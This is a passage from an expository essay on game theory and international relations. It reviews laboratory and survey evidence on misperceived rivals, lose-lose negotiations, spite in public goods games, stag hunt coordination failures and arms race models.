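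Kertzer and colleagues explain this with a model from social psychology. People estimate a group's opinion by combining their own opinion with a stereotype of the group, and they give their own more weight if the group seems similar to them. Foreign-policy professionals see the public as unlike themselves, so they rely mainly on a stereotype of the public as inward-looking. Even those who favoured an internationalist policy tended to underestimate how many other Americans favoured it.

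In an accompanying experiment, 588 elites and 1,000 members of the public read about a proposed military intervention that NATO either supported or opposed. NATO's support raised approval by similar amounts in both groups, but the elites underestimated its effect on the public. Elites who most strongly stereotyped the public as isolationist made the largest errors, and elites as a whole judged public opinion less accurately than members of the public did.

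The same model could produce a perceptual dilemma, though Kertzer and colleagues did not test it on foreign rivals. Suppose an official thinks her own government would be 90 per cent likely to reduce its weapons if it trusted the other side, but, based on her stereotype of the rival, thinks the rival only 10 per cent likely to do so. If she gives her own government's attitude a weight of 0.2 and the stereotype a weight of 0.8, her estimate for the rival is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent. That is below the 50 per cent at which reducing becomes worthwhile, so she will advise arming. If the rival seemed more like her own country and the weights were reversed, her estimate would be 74 per cent and she would advise reducing.

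In this example the official would do better to assume that the rival is just like her own government. Security analysts call that assumption mirror imaging and usually treat it as an error. One purpose of *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph on how Americans and Chinese judge each other, is to avoid it. But mirror imaging is an error only if the rival really is different, and that is the question in dispute.

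The surveys show that experts can be confidently and collectively wrong about other people's preferences even when opinion polls are there to correct them. No pollster can survey a rival's leadership, and its leaders may lie, so errors about rivals seem at least as likely. But governments spend heavily on finding out what their rivals want, and may study them more closely than they study their own voters. The surveys also don't show which direction errors about rivals would take, because overestimating the American public's isolationism doesn't lead anyone to overestimate China's aggressiveness.

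A government can also be too trusting. If A thinks B has the ranking in Matrix 5 when B actually has the one in Matrix 6, A will reduce its arms, B will arm, and A will get its worst outcome. Jervis (1988) notes that governments have blundered into war both by overestimating and by underestimating an opponent's hostility. Critics of American arms control think the usual American mistake is to underestimate it. According to the introduction to Dodge (2026), a work covering a century of arms control agreements, hostile political goals drive rivals to arm, and Americans keep expecting both sides to gain from treaties that the rivals use to seek an advantage.

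In *War or Peace* (2017), 320 students from the United States, China and Japan played a game in which either player could attack first. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other, and Americans, more often than they attacked their compatriots. In a second study, 127 American adults watched interviews that portrayed economic ties with China as either good or bad. Those who saw the favourable version made fewer pre-emptive attacks on Chinese players, and most attacks seemed to be defensive. This fits the idea that people who would rather not fight may do so out of suspicion, but the players were not officials or choosing for a country.

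In a survey experiment in China and the United States, published in 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek asked people to see things from the other side, an obvious remedy if each side misjudges the other's motives. This changed their policy preferences, often towards escalation. One possible reason is that someone who thinks Matrix 6 describes the situation and carefully imagines being B will imagine wanting to arm.

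### Conciliatory first moves

An action that an exploiter would not take should be more persuasive than an effort of imagination. Plous (1987) tested this in one of two papers he gave the main title *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. Subjects played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. Status Quo matched the subject's behaviour, while Disarmament Initiatives cooperated unconditionally for a while before it began matching.

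Under Status Quo, subjects kept competing in both games, and their attitudes and emotions stayed competitive. Under Disarmament Initiatives, they cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Matching might fail because it can seem to confirm a subject's suspicions. If she arms, the other player arms in return, as Matrix 6 predicts. If the other player instead keeps reducing while she arms, that player is doing something Matrix 6 rules out. Once she notices this, she has good reason to reduce too, because Matrix 4 gives her 4 for reducing and 3 for arming. A subject in a prisoner's dilemma who learned the same thing about the other player would still be tempted to arm.

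The experiment shows that the remedy works when the diagnosis is right, but not that the diagnosis was right for the superpowers, since Plous assigned the payoffs himself. Laboratory results are also hard to extend to governments. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* (1990), a review of this kind of research, ends with the problem of linking small-scale processes to relations among nations.

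In 1993 Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit, which caps what the first side can lose. Suppose that A and B are both arming and expect 13 more rounds, with the ranks as payoffs. If both keep arming, A gets 26. If A reduces for three rounds while B keeps arming, and B then joins in for the other ten, A gets 3 + 40 = 43. If B does not join in, A goes back to arming and gets 3 + 20 = 23. The initiative is worth trying if the chance that B will respond is at least 15 per cent.

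A government completely convinced of Matrix 6 would put that chance at zero and never begin, so the remedy needs someone on one side who has some doubt. The calculation would also be very different if a country could lose its independence after three rounds of weakness.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how large a first move should be. A benign state has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and a hostile state has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but only the probability that the other is benign or hostile. They play two rounds, and the first can have lower or higher stakes than the second. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations.

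The second-round payoffs had the same order and even spacing as those in Matrices 4 and 6. A benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting on a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player earned 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 for defecting on a cooperator, with the other payoffs unchanged.

Suppose that each player has a one in three chance of being benign, that the first round has the same stakes as the second, and that players expect only benign partners to cooperate in the first. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gives up 11 cents on average in that round, because the partner is probably hostile, but gains 22 cents on average in the second, because a benign partner will now trust him. A hostile player who pretended to be benign would also gain 22 cents, by exploiting that trust, but would give up 33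 cents in the first round. Only benign players therefore gain overall by cooperating in the first round, so doing so is a believable sign that a player is benign.

If the first round is worth less than two-thirds as much as the second, a hostile player can gain by pretending to be benign. The risk is too great for a benign player if the first round is worth more than twice as much. Kydd showed that a suitable range always exists between these limits, however little the two sides trust each other at the start. This contradicts the offensive realists, international relations theorists who hold that states must assume the worst of one another.

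The results supported Kydd's predictions about the direction of the effects. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative first moves, but few players risked cooperating.

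But people cooperated much less than the model predicted. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes concluded that reassurance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and that the offensive realists may be right about how people behave even if their theory is illogical. These subjects at least knew the true odds. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides are benign but each thinks the other probably isn't, so a first move has to overcome a mistaken belief.

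Governments may be slower to change their minds than students playing alone. In an experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less in response to new information. Another of his studies, from 2018, found that how credible members of the Knesset found the same costly signal varied with their general outlook on foreign policy. Both studies concerned signals of resolve, so they are only indirect evidence about signals of goodwill.

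The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that other countries did not match American nuclear restraint, and that the Soviet Union sometimes acted when the United States held back, and vice versa. If so, this is evidence against the idea that restraint is reliably returned. It is weaker evidence against a perceptual dilemma, because a government that is sure its rival will arm has no reason to respond to a pause. Much depends on whether the restraint was clear enough, and a large enough sacrifice, to reveal a motive. A hostile government would have ignored a cancelled missile programme, but a peaceful one might also have ignored it if it thought the cancellation was due to the budget.

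## Experiments in which people miss or find a shared interest

It is hard to settle whether the superpowers misread each other, because nobody could look up what Soviet leaders wanted. In a laboratory game, the experimenters set the payoffs, so they can tell when two people have missed something that both wanted, or have trusted each other in a game that rewards betrayal. But they can't control what else the players care about, and this is the source of several disputes over the results.

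### Negotiators who want the same thing

A company and a job candidate have to agree on the city where she will work. MIT's *Negotiator's Dilemma*, a set of slides for a negotiation course, gives each side these points.

| City | Recruiter | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Atlanta | 900 | 900 |
| Chicago | 600 | 600 |
| Boston | 300 | 300 |
| New York | 0 | 0 |

The candidate and the recruiter both do best if the job is in San Francisco. But if the candidate assumes that the company wants her in New York, she may propose Chicago as a fair compromise, and the recruiter may accept if he or she assumes that the candidate wants New York. Each then gets 600 points instead of 1,200, and both may be pleased to have met halfway.

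Thompson and Hrebec (1996) use the term "lose-lose agreement" for a deal in which someone misjudges the other person's interests and the two miss out on something they both want. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. Some people settled for less even after realising that both sides wanted the same thing.

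*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes one of Thompson's simulations, in which pairs negotiated over eight issues and both sides had exactly the same preferences on two of them. Thirty-nine per cent of the pairs missed the best outcome on at least one of those two. Even when pairs found it, negotiators often believed they had beaten the other side, although both sides had wanted the same thing.

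In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) examined whether people miss shared interests because of what they expect. In two studies, most negotiators began by believing that the other party's interests were completely opposed to their own. Those who learned otherwise mostly did so within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

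Thompson and Hastie also found that people make two separate errors, both of which the MIT exercise can illustrate. The candidate gets up to 4,000 points from a large bonus but only 1,600 from a long vacation, while the recruiter gets up to 1,600 from a small bonus and 4,000 from a short vacation. Their interests conflict on both issues. A negotiator who makes the fixed-sum error also assumes that the two sides care equally about each issue, so that one side's gain must equal the other's loss. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 2,800 points, but each gets 4,000 if the recruiter gives way on the bonus and the candidate gives way on the vacation.

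The incompatibility error is to imagine a conflict where none exists, as with the city. The two errors seemed to be unrelated, so someone who is good at finding trades may still bargain over a point everybody agrees on. Across the whole MIT exercise, splitting every issue gives each side 2,400 points, and the best deal on the slides gives each 6,600. Of that 4,200-point difference, 1,800 points come from the city and the job assignment, where both parties had the same preferences.

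Misperception may not explain every missed agreement, because negotiators sometimes have good reason to hide what they want. If the candidate admits that she would love San Francisco, the recruiter can pretend to prefer New York and demand a shorter vacation in return for "giving way". The MIT slides include a warning about this risk. Both sides want the same city, but they negotiate it alongside issues on which they disagree, so two careful bargainers might both keep quiet about it. The 39 per cent figure could therefore reflect some caution as well as error. Thompson and Hastie's evidence about what people expected on arrival is harder to explain as caution.

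Bazerman suggests that negotiators can find shared interests without revealing much by making several offers at once that they value equally. For example, a job candidate can pair the cities they like less with larger bonuses. The recruiter's choice among the offers then reveals which city the company prefers.

People also judge a proposal by who made it. Bazerman writes that Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger described an arms reduction plan to two groups in 1990. They correctly told one group that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and led the other to think it came from President Reagan.

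| Whom does the plan favour? | Told it was Gorbachev's | Told it was Reagan's |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| Both equally | 28% | 45% |
| The United States | 16% | 27% |

Some of this difference is reasonable. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet interests than the respondents did, so his support was a sign that the plan suited Moscow. But a plan that suits Moscow is bad for Washington only if the two countries' interests are opposed. Congressman Floyd Spence assumed they were when discussing SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear weapons. He said the Russians would accept only a treaty that was in their best interest, and in that case "it can't be in our best interest".

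Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found in three studies that people about to negotiate with several others held the fixed-pie assumption less strongly than people about to negotiate with just one. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that negotiators discovered compatible interests more often when at least one side was a team, though teams of friends judged the other side less accurately than teams of strangers.

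In a Japanese experiment by Fukuno and Ohbuchi (1997), 17 pairs of negotiators saw their interests as less opposed than they were, the opposite of the error found in America. The sample is too small to support a claim about national character, but the result is a reason not to assume that the American finding applies to people everywhere.

### Public goods in which giving everything pays best

In a public goods game where each unit given returns more than a unit to the giver, giving earns a player the most whatever the others do. Players therefore don't have to guess what the others want, as negotiators do. If they still hold back, they must have misunderstood their payoffs or care about something other than those payoffs.

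*The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) reports an experiment with students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Students played in groups of seven, and each had 10 units a round to keep or give to the group. In ten rounds, each unit given returned 0.7 units to every member, and in another ten it returned about 1.43. A selfish player should give nothing at the lower return and all 10 units at the higher one. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) reports a repeat of the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai and compares them with 56 of the original Japanese students.

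| Average units given, out of 10 | Return of 0.7 | Return of 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, lower return first | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Japan, higher return first | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| China, lower return first | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| China, higher return first | 3.6 | 7.4 |

All four groups gave much more at the higher return, when giving was profitable, so the students clearly responded to the incentive. But the Japanese students' giving was further from the full amount at the higher return than it was from zero at the lower one. This surprised Saijo and Nakamura, who attributed it to spite.

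In the payoff table, each student gets 1,200 points if all seven give everything. If one keeps all his units while the others give theirs, he gets 1,149 and they each get 1,029. A spiteful student can therefore give up 51 points to finish 120 ahead of the others. He will do that if he cares enough about his rank, just as a hunter who cared about being ahead would desert a shared deer.

There are three possible explanations besides spite. Players may be confused about the payoffs. They may dislike extreme choices, and avoid both 0 and 10 whatever the incentives. Some may also give out of kindness, which would explain why people give when it loses them money, but not why they hold back when giving would earn them money. The four explanations predict different mistakes, and different behavior when a player's partners are computers, which have no welfare to care about.

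| Explanation | When giving pays best | When keeping pays best | With computers as partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Gives too little | Gives nothing | No reason to hold back |
| Kindness | Gives everything | Gives too much | No reason to give at a loss |
| Confusion | Gives too little | Gives too much | Same as with people |
| Dislike of extremes | Gives too little | Gives too much | Same as with people |

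Spite explains the students' individual choices rather poorly. At the higher return, a student who keeps a unit loses about 5 points but moves 12 points further ahead of each of the others. If he values a point of lead at more than about 0.43 of a point of income, he does best to keep everything, and otherwise to give everything. Yet the Japanese students gave all 10 units in roughly four decisions out of ten, nothing in one out of ten, and an amount in between in the rest. A constant desire to be ahead doesn't predict those in-between amounts, although a desire that came and went might.

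Saijo and colleagues offered a statistical test as evidence of spite. They found that when Japanese students gave 6 units or fewer, they gave less if the others had given more in the previous round. But the researchers selected these low gifts by their size, which is what they were trying to explain, so the estimate would tend to be negative even if nobody was spiteful.

A questionnaire after the Shanghai sessions gives better evidence that at least some players saw the opportunity. More than half of the students showed that they had realised they could beat the others by holding back, and said they had preferred to make money. A Canadian team that used the same design in 2001 found no spite either.

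Students in both countries gave more at the higher return if they had already played ten rounds at the lower one, which suggests some confusion. Practice might have taught them how the fund worked, but why it would make them kinder is less clear. If students were steadily learning, however, their gifts at the higher return should have risen over the ten rounds, and they did not reliably do so.

Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000) ran a cleaner test in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*. In groups of four, each player divided nine tokens between a common account and a private one. In some of the Japanese sessions, a token in the common account paid 20 yen to everyone in the group, and a token in the private account paid its owner one of ten amounts between 2 and 38 yen. Players made a separate decision for each amount. A player lost 6 yen by keeping a token when the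 private account paid 14 yen, and lost the same by contributing one when it paid 26 yen. Because mistakes in either direction cost the same, careless players should have made both kinds about equally often.

In these sessions and the matching Dutch ones, players kept 8.9 per cent of their tokens when they should have given them, and gave away 36 per cent when they should have kept them. Careless errors cannot explain most of that giving, and neither can a dislike of extremes, which should pull people towards the middle equally from both ends. In the remaining sessions, private returns were sometimes so high that a gift cost the giver more than it brought the whole group. Players then gave almost nothing, so they were willing to make an extreme choice when it was plainly sensible.

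The experiment had 240 participants across the four countries. In the main sessions, the share of tokens that players wrongly kept was 11 per cent in Japan, 13 in the United States, 6 in the Netherlands and 3 in Spain, and these differences were not statistically reliable. This counts against the idea that Japanese players are unusually spiteful, though with 12 groups in each country the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The Tsukuba students had kept between a quarter and two-fifths of their units when giving paid. Players in the four-country experiment may have made this mistake much less often because they saw ten private returns side by side, which made it hard to overlook that keeping pays at some returns and not at others.

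In *Resistance to Extreme Strategies*, the biologists Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) also changed the game so that a selfish player would do best to give everything. Giving rose but stayed below 100 per cent, and players still saw their group mates as competitors. Since neither selfishness nor kindness would make players give less than everything, they concluded that people resist both complete cooperation and complete defection. This can't be true of everybody, because in Saijo and colleagues' data, 22 of the 56 Chinese students and 9 of the 56 Japanese students gave all 10 units in all ten rounds at the higher return.

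Maxwell Burton-Chellew has since tried to isolate the effect of confusion. In *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games* (2013), he and Stuart West had some people put coins into a "black box" that returned a payoff, without telling them that other people were involved. These players gave about as much as players who knew the rules. When the experimenters made it especially clear how gifts helped the others, players gave less.

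Players in the black box still affect one another's payoffs, which may influence what each of them learns. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) describes a version that avoids this by connecting each participant to simulated players who choose at random. People learned at about the same rate in both versions.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, asked why giving usually declines over repeated rounds. One theory is that fair-minded players stop giving when they see others keep their money, and another is that confused players slowly learn that giving doesn't pay. Most experiments show players both what their group mates gave and what they themselves earned, so either theory can explain the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information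 in a game with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that learning mattered more than fair-mindedness.

A consistent misunderstanding, unlike carelessness, could push people in one direction, so these results need not conflict with those of Brandts and colleagues. Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West reported an example in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016). When people played with computers, many still matched their gifts to what the computers gave, and those who misunderstood how to earn the most money gave more. Someone who believes that the best gift depends on what the others give has mistaken a prisoner's dilemma for something closer to a stag hunt.

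### Which game people think they are playing

In *Mind Games*, Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2012) studied such beliefs more directly by asking people to set out a conflict as a table of payoffs. If two players each rank four outcomes, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to fill in the table. (DeCanio and Fremstad counted 144 games because they ignored the order of the rows and columns.) More than 70 per cent of people drew one of four games, three of which were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.

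The fourth was the maximizing difference game. Cooperating is dominant, as in the harmony game, but a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of them. In Bruns's Concord, for example, the defector drops from rank 4 to 3 and leaves the cooperator with 2. The Tsukuba game at the higher return was of this kind, since a student could give up 51 points to gain a lead of 120. People who draw this table seem to recognise that defecting would lower their own payoff, but still think of the other person as a rival.

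So in two of the four popular games, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator. People do not automatically see conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, and they seem to arrive at the idea of an apparent dilemma without any training in game theory. In seven studies, Halevy and colleagues found that the game people had in mind was related to whether they assumed a fixed pie, how much they cooperated and whether they used deception in negotiation. However, a drawing shows only what someone believes about a conflict, so checking whether the belief is right requires separate evidence.

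Other experimenters have given people a real prisoner's dilemma and asked how they see it. Kollock (1998), in *Transforming Social Dilemmas*, did this with members of student fraternities in Los Angeles. Defecting on a cooperator (T) paid the most money, but the students often rated mutual cooperation (R) higher. They were more likely to do so if their partner belonged to their own fraternity.

The students may not have been mistaken. If they would have felt bad about cheating a fraternity brother, their ratings correctly describe their effective payoffs. They would have been mistaken only if they thought cooperating would earn them more money, or if they expected to dislike cheating but then did not mind it.

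*Social Exchange and Reciprocity* (Kiyonari, Tanida and Yamagishi, 2000) examines why people make such choices. In some of its one-round games, the second player chose after learning that the first had cooperated, much as in the earlier test with a visible commitment. A player who wants only money would defect, but many second players cooperated, as they would in a stag hunt.

Kiyonari and colleagues considered whether these players were simply confused, but preferred another explanation. In ordinary life people usually meet again or hear about each other, so cheating a cooperative partner tends to do the cheater more harm than good. People may therefore follow a rule of thumb in the laboratory, treating every exchange as one in which mutual cooperation is best, even though that rule works poorly in a single anonymous game.

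This explanation would also fit some of Burton-Chellew's players, because people might follow a rule of thumb even when their partner is a computer. But that habit can't explain why players gave less when the experimenters spelled out how gifts helped other people. Probably some people misunderstand the payoffs, some follow a habit and some prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, but researchers can't tell which from a single choice.

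If the stakes or the partners changed, people who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they misread the payoffs would behave differently from people who cooperate because they dislike cheating. Those who misread the payoffs should start defecting once an experimenter explains them, whereas those who dislike cheating should not. A company or government that seems to treat a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt might likewise stop cooperating as soon as an adviser works out what it would gain by defecting.

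### What a game's name can change

How people see a game can also depend on its name. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They told some pairs that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game", but the payoffs were the same. In the first round, about a third of the players cooperated in the "Wall Street Game" and about two-thirds in the "Community Game".

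Before the games, people who knew the students had picked some as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect, but the two groups cooperated about equally often. The people who made these predictions also greatly underestimated how much the game's name would matter. Liberman and colleagues found the same pattern with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions.

The name didn't change the prize money. But these pairs played more than one round, so even a selfish player could have had a reason to start by cooperating with someone who seemed likely to cooperate in return. If that doesn't explain the result, the name must have changed either what the players wanted or what they expected of each other.

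Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, separated these two possibilities. They called a prisoner's dilemma either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", and again the first name produced more cooperation when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when only one player had a choice to make, and when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those cases too. They concluded that the name had changed people's beliefs about their partners and helped them coordinate.

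That would make sense if many players had the preferences of stag hunters. The two players who would feel £3 worth of guilt about defecting on a cooperator each do best to cooperate if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to. If both expect a partner to cooperate one time in three in the Wall Street Game and two times in three in the Community Game, they will both defect under the first name and both cooperate under the second, and each outcome will seem to confirm what they expected. A pair who felt no guilt would defect under either name, even if they held the same beliefs about their partners.

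A discouraging name could therefore reduce cooperation in a stag hunt by leading people who would like to cooperate to expect betrayal. An encouraging name helps less reliably. It can help people who must choose without knowing what the other will do, but in the experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues it made no difference once a player could see the other's move.

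## Why parties with a shared interest may still fail to cooperate

A player in a stag hunt does best to cooperate if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. In the examples so far, the minimum probability required has ranged from one in seventeen to four in five. A short calculation gives this minimum for any stag hunt and shows what would change it.

### Required confidence and risk dominance

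Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good if

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what the player would lose by defecting on a cooperator, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. On the right is fear, multiplied by the chance of meeting a defector. Solving for p gives the required confidence:

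p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate (R), 3 for defecting alone (T), 2 if both defect (P) and 0 for cooperating alone (S). Cooperating then gives a player more on average only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. A player who thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to cooperate gets 2.4 on average by cooperating and 2.6 by defecting, so she should defect. If the other player thinks the same way, both defect and each gets 2, when both could have had 4.

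The joint gain, R − P, does not appear in the formula. If R and T both rose by 100, mutual cooperation would be worth 104, but the required confidence would still be two-thirds, because a lone defector would also get the extra 100. Telling the parties how much they would gain from peace may therefore do little to make them cooperate, unless a defector would not get that gain.

| Change | R | T | P | S | Required confidence |
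|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Cooperating together pays more | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Defecting on a cooperator pays less | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Defecting together pays less | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Cooperating alone costs less | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| R and T both rise by 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

Robert Jervis listed the same four helpful changes in a 1978 essay on the security dilemma, the problem that weapons one state buys for defence make its neighbours feel less safe. He also included anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate, which raises p instead of lowering the level p has to reach.

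Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if the required confidence is below one half, so that a player who thought the other equally likely to cooperate or defect would cooperate. If it is above one half, defection is risk dominant. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the equilibrium both players prefer is therefore the riskier one. Mutual cooperation is better because R exceeds P, but the risk of cooperating also depends on T and S, the payoffs when the players' choices differ.

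John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined risk dominance, at first thought that rational players would choose the equilibrium that was better for both, even if it was riskier. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and used risk dominance to determine which equilibrium they would choose.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

People follow neither rule consistently. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects, who changed partners between rounds and could not talk. In games where players needed to be 50 to 90 per cent confident that their partner would cooperate before cooperating was the better choice, the share who cooperated in the eighth round ranged from none to nine in ten.

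One of the eight was an experiment that Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published in 2001. Groups of eight played one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. The required confidence was 80 per cent in all three, but the cost of a wrong choice differed. The table puts the payoffs on a scale where R is 45 and S is 0. (The results for the first game include a later repeat of it.)

| R | T | P | S | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 |
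|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 75% | 71% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 53% | 31% |

Fewer than 80 per cent cooperated at the start of each game, so defecting paid better on average. If 60 per cent of the others cooperate, a defector earns on average 3 more than a cooperator in the first game and 10 more in the third. Battalio and his colleagues concluded that this difference in incentives helped to explain why behaviour differed between the games.

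But a defector in the third game was also sure of at least 35, and mutual cooperation was worth only 5 more than mutual defection, compared with 33 in the first game. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes an attempt to separate these influences. Increasing the incentive did not affect people's choices when the relative spread of the two choices' payoffs stayed the same, but changing that spread had a large effect. Whichever explanation is right, required confidence cannot be the only factor, because it was the same in all three games.

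Groups playing the same game also differed in how many members cooperated. By the eighth round of the first game, one group had three cooperators out of eight and another had eight. In the third game, the number ranged from none to six.

In a new experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 students play sixteen stag hunts at once, with new partners in each of 15 rounds. Each player's payoff was always 90 if both cooperated (R) and 60 if neither did (P), so the joint gain from cooperating never changed. Five of the games show the pattern.

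| T | S | Required confidence | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation generally fell as the required confidence rose, and the differences between games grew with experience. But risk dominance did not reliably predict cooperation. More people ended up cooperating in the fourth game than in the second, even though cooperation was risk dominant only in the second. When other students played the third game by itself, cooperation rose over the rounds to a high level. So people facing the same payoffs can succeed or fail at cooperating depending on what else they are doing at the time.

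Risk aversion does not seem to explain the failures. In some sessions the experimenters paid people in chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make them care only about the average result, but behaviour hardly changed.

### When one doubter is enough

Hume thought that two neighbours could drain a meadow together but a thousand could not. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested something like this with students at Texas A&M University. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiment in detail. In each round, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of his or her own effort.

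If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, whatever the level, because a student who chooses less saves 10 cents a unit but loses 20, and one who chooses more pays 10 cents a unit and gains nothing.

The groups had 14 to 16 members, who could not talk and usually learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had dropped to the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent immediately chose 7, the highest effort, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84 per cent were at the lowest effort within five rounds, even though nearly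 all had just chosen the highest. The students evidently understood the game, since they changed their behaviour so sharply when the cost changed.

The experimenters also split some of the students into small groups, nearly all of them pairs, with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round. With a fixed partner, a student may find it worth losing a few cents by choosing a high effort, because the partner may see the result and follow. A student who will never meet the partner again gains nothing by teaching them.

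The formula for required confidence shows why group size matters. Suppose that 7 and 1 are the only choices. R is then $1.30, T and P are 70 cents and S is 10 cents, so a student should choose 7 if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. A single partner needs to be only 50 per cent likely to choose 7. With 14 others choosing independently, each needs to be about 95 per cent likely to, because 0.95 to the 14th power is roughly one half. A student may therefore be right to choose 1 even when each of the others will probably choose 7.

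In related experiments, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine nearly always settled on their starting median within ten rounds. One or two doubters could no longer lower everyone's effort, but groups that started at a middle level did not rise to the highest one.

### How a small doubt spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that, unlike the Texas students, do not know each other's payoffs. Each decides whether to build new weapons, and if neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains a small amount µ if the other does not build. A government that does not build loses d if the other does.

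The loss d is larger than any possible cost, so every government would rather build than be the only one without the weapons. A government builds regardless of what the other does if c is below µ, but most prefers that neither build if c is above µ.

Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Each government then has a 5 per cent chance of being one that always builds. Building is worthwhile for a government if its cost is below (1 − p)µ + pd, where p is the chance that the other government builds. Each line of the table is used to calculate the next.

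| Chance that the other builds | Building pays if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 |
| 11% | 1.46 |
| 18% | 2.15 |
| 27% | 2.98 |
| 37% | 3.97 |
| 50% | 5.17 |
| 65% | 6.60 |
| 82% | 8.32 |

At the first step, a government with a cost of 0.7 doesn't want an arms race, but a 5 per cent risk of losing 10 is enough to make it build. That raises the chance that the other side is facing a builder from 5 to 11 per cent, which leads governments with somewhat higher costs to build too, and the process repeats. By the last line, every government does better by building, since no cost exceeds 8. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although nine times out of ten both governments would have preferred none.

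Even two governments for which peace looks fairly safe end up in the arms race. If each had a cost of 6 and both knew it, each would need to be only 42 per cent sure that the other wouldn't build in order to hold back itself. In the full game, where neither knows the other's cost, both build.

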